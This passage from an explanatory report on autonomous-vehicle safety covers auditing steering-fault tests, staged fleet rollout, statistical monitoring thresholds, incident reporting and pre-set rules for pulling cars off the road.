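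*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites safety-case frameworks published by Waymo and the self-driving truck company Aurora. A framework lets outsiders examine how a company reasons, but they need the test results to judge whether its cars are safe. Similarly, an audit of a company's procedures can confirm that staff investigate steering faults, but not that the second motor works. To verify the motor, an auditor could choose 50 of the 3,000 trials at random, check their raw data and repeat some of the trials on the track.

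### Releasing the fleet in stages

A staged release limits the harm from mistakes missed in review but, as with software updates, a small stage reveals only frequent problems. The next table uses the earlier rates for false alarms and steering-motor faults, and the upper limit for unsafe responses.

| Cars | False alarms per year | Steering-motor faults per year | Unsafe responses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
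| 40 | 67 | 0.7 | 0.0007 |
| 400 | 670 | 7 | 0.007 |
| 4,000 | 6,700 | 67 | 0.07 |

With forty cars, the operator can learn within months whether the diagnostics raise too many false alarms. But those cars will probably have at most one steering-motor fault in a year, so a good first year provides almost no evidence about the response to such a fault. The operator must therefore finish the injection tests before expanding the fleet.

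As with backup brakes, the operator could test the takeover in every car each morning by switching off one steering motor in the depot. The full fleet would complete more than 3,000 of these tests a day, but under nearly identical conditions, so they can't replace the representative trials.

### Warning signs before a crash

Once the cars are in service, the operator can compare their faults with the safety case's predictions. If the prediction is 67 steering-motor faults a year, the fleet should average between five and six a month. Twelve or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 80, so a count that high could trigger an investigation.

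When an operator monitors many kinds of fault, chance alone will produce some alarms. If it watched 50 parts with the same expected number of faults and the same threshold, it would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. Raising the threshold to 14 faults would reduce this to about one every ten months, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a doubling in one part's failure rate in a given month from 44% to 23%. A lower threshold is reasonable if an alarm leads only to a closer inspection, but grounding the fleet should require stronger evidence.

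Backups that fail their daily test, cars that drift unusually far after a fault, and longer waits for remote help are also useful warning signs, and they can appear well before an injury. If unsafe responses occurred at the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 faults, the full fleet would have only a 6% chance of one or more in a year. A single case would therefore be a good reason to look for an error in the estimate, even if nobody was hurt.

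Werling and colleagues suggest having a team analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. If the manoeuvres cluster on one stretch of road, the company would stop using the system there under criteria set in advance.

### Reporting duties

Regulators need some of the same information. The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, and require each car to store safety-related data. In the US, NHTSA asked in 2026 for approval to continue its incident reporting for another three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

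Shorter reports take less work, but a regulator that is told only about serious incidents may miss a rise in faults that end in safe stops. The operator should therefore keep its own record of every fault and response, along with the distance driven and the age of the part, and keep failed parts long enough to examine them.

### When to take cars off the road

The operator should decide what will trigger a withdrawal before the fleet starts driving, because each hour without service costs money. The rules could look like this:

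| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Steering-motor faults exceed the threshold, but every car stops safely | Examine the failed motors and keep the fleet running |
| One car responds unsafely to a steering fault | Keep cars with the same steering system off fast roads until engineers find the cause |
| Both steering motors fail in one car | Park all cars with the same steering system |
| A wheel comes loose | Inspect cars with parts from the same batch or recent work by the same depot before their next trip |
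| Several cars stop unexpectedly in one area | Keep the fleet out of that area |

The response to a double motor failure is strict because such a failure would contradict the assumption that most affects the steering estimate. One double failure among 67 faults in a year would suggest that roughly 1% to 2% of faults disable both motors, which would raise the estimated risk more than tenfold. If engineers later found that the cause was limited to one batch or one depot, the operator could release the other cars.

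Someone must have the authority to apply these rules at any hour without first asking the people responsible for revenue. Staff also need to practise, since they may have to bring back hundreds of cars while the phone network or a depot is down.

Before the parked cars return to service, the operator should repeat the fault injection tests with the repaired steering system. The 3,000 trials tested the old design, and a change that prevents both motors from failing together could also alter how quickly the second motor takes over.
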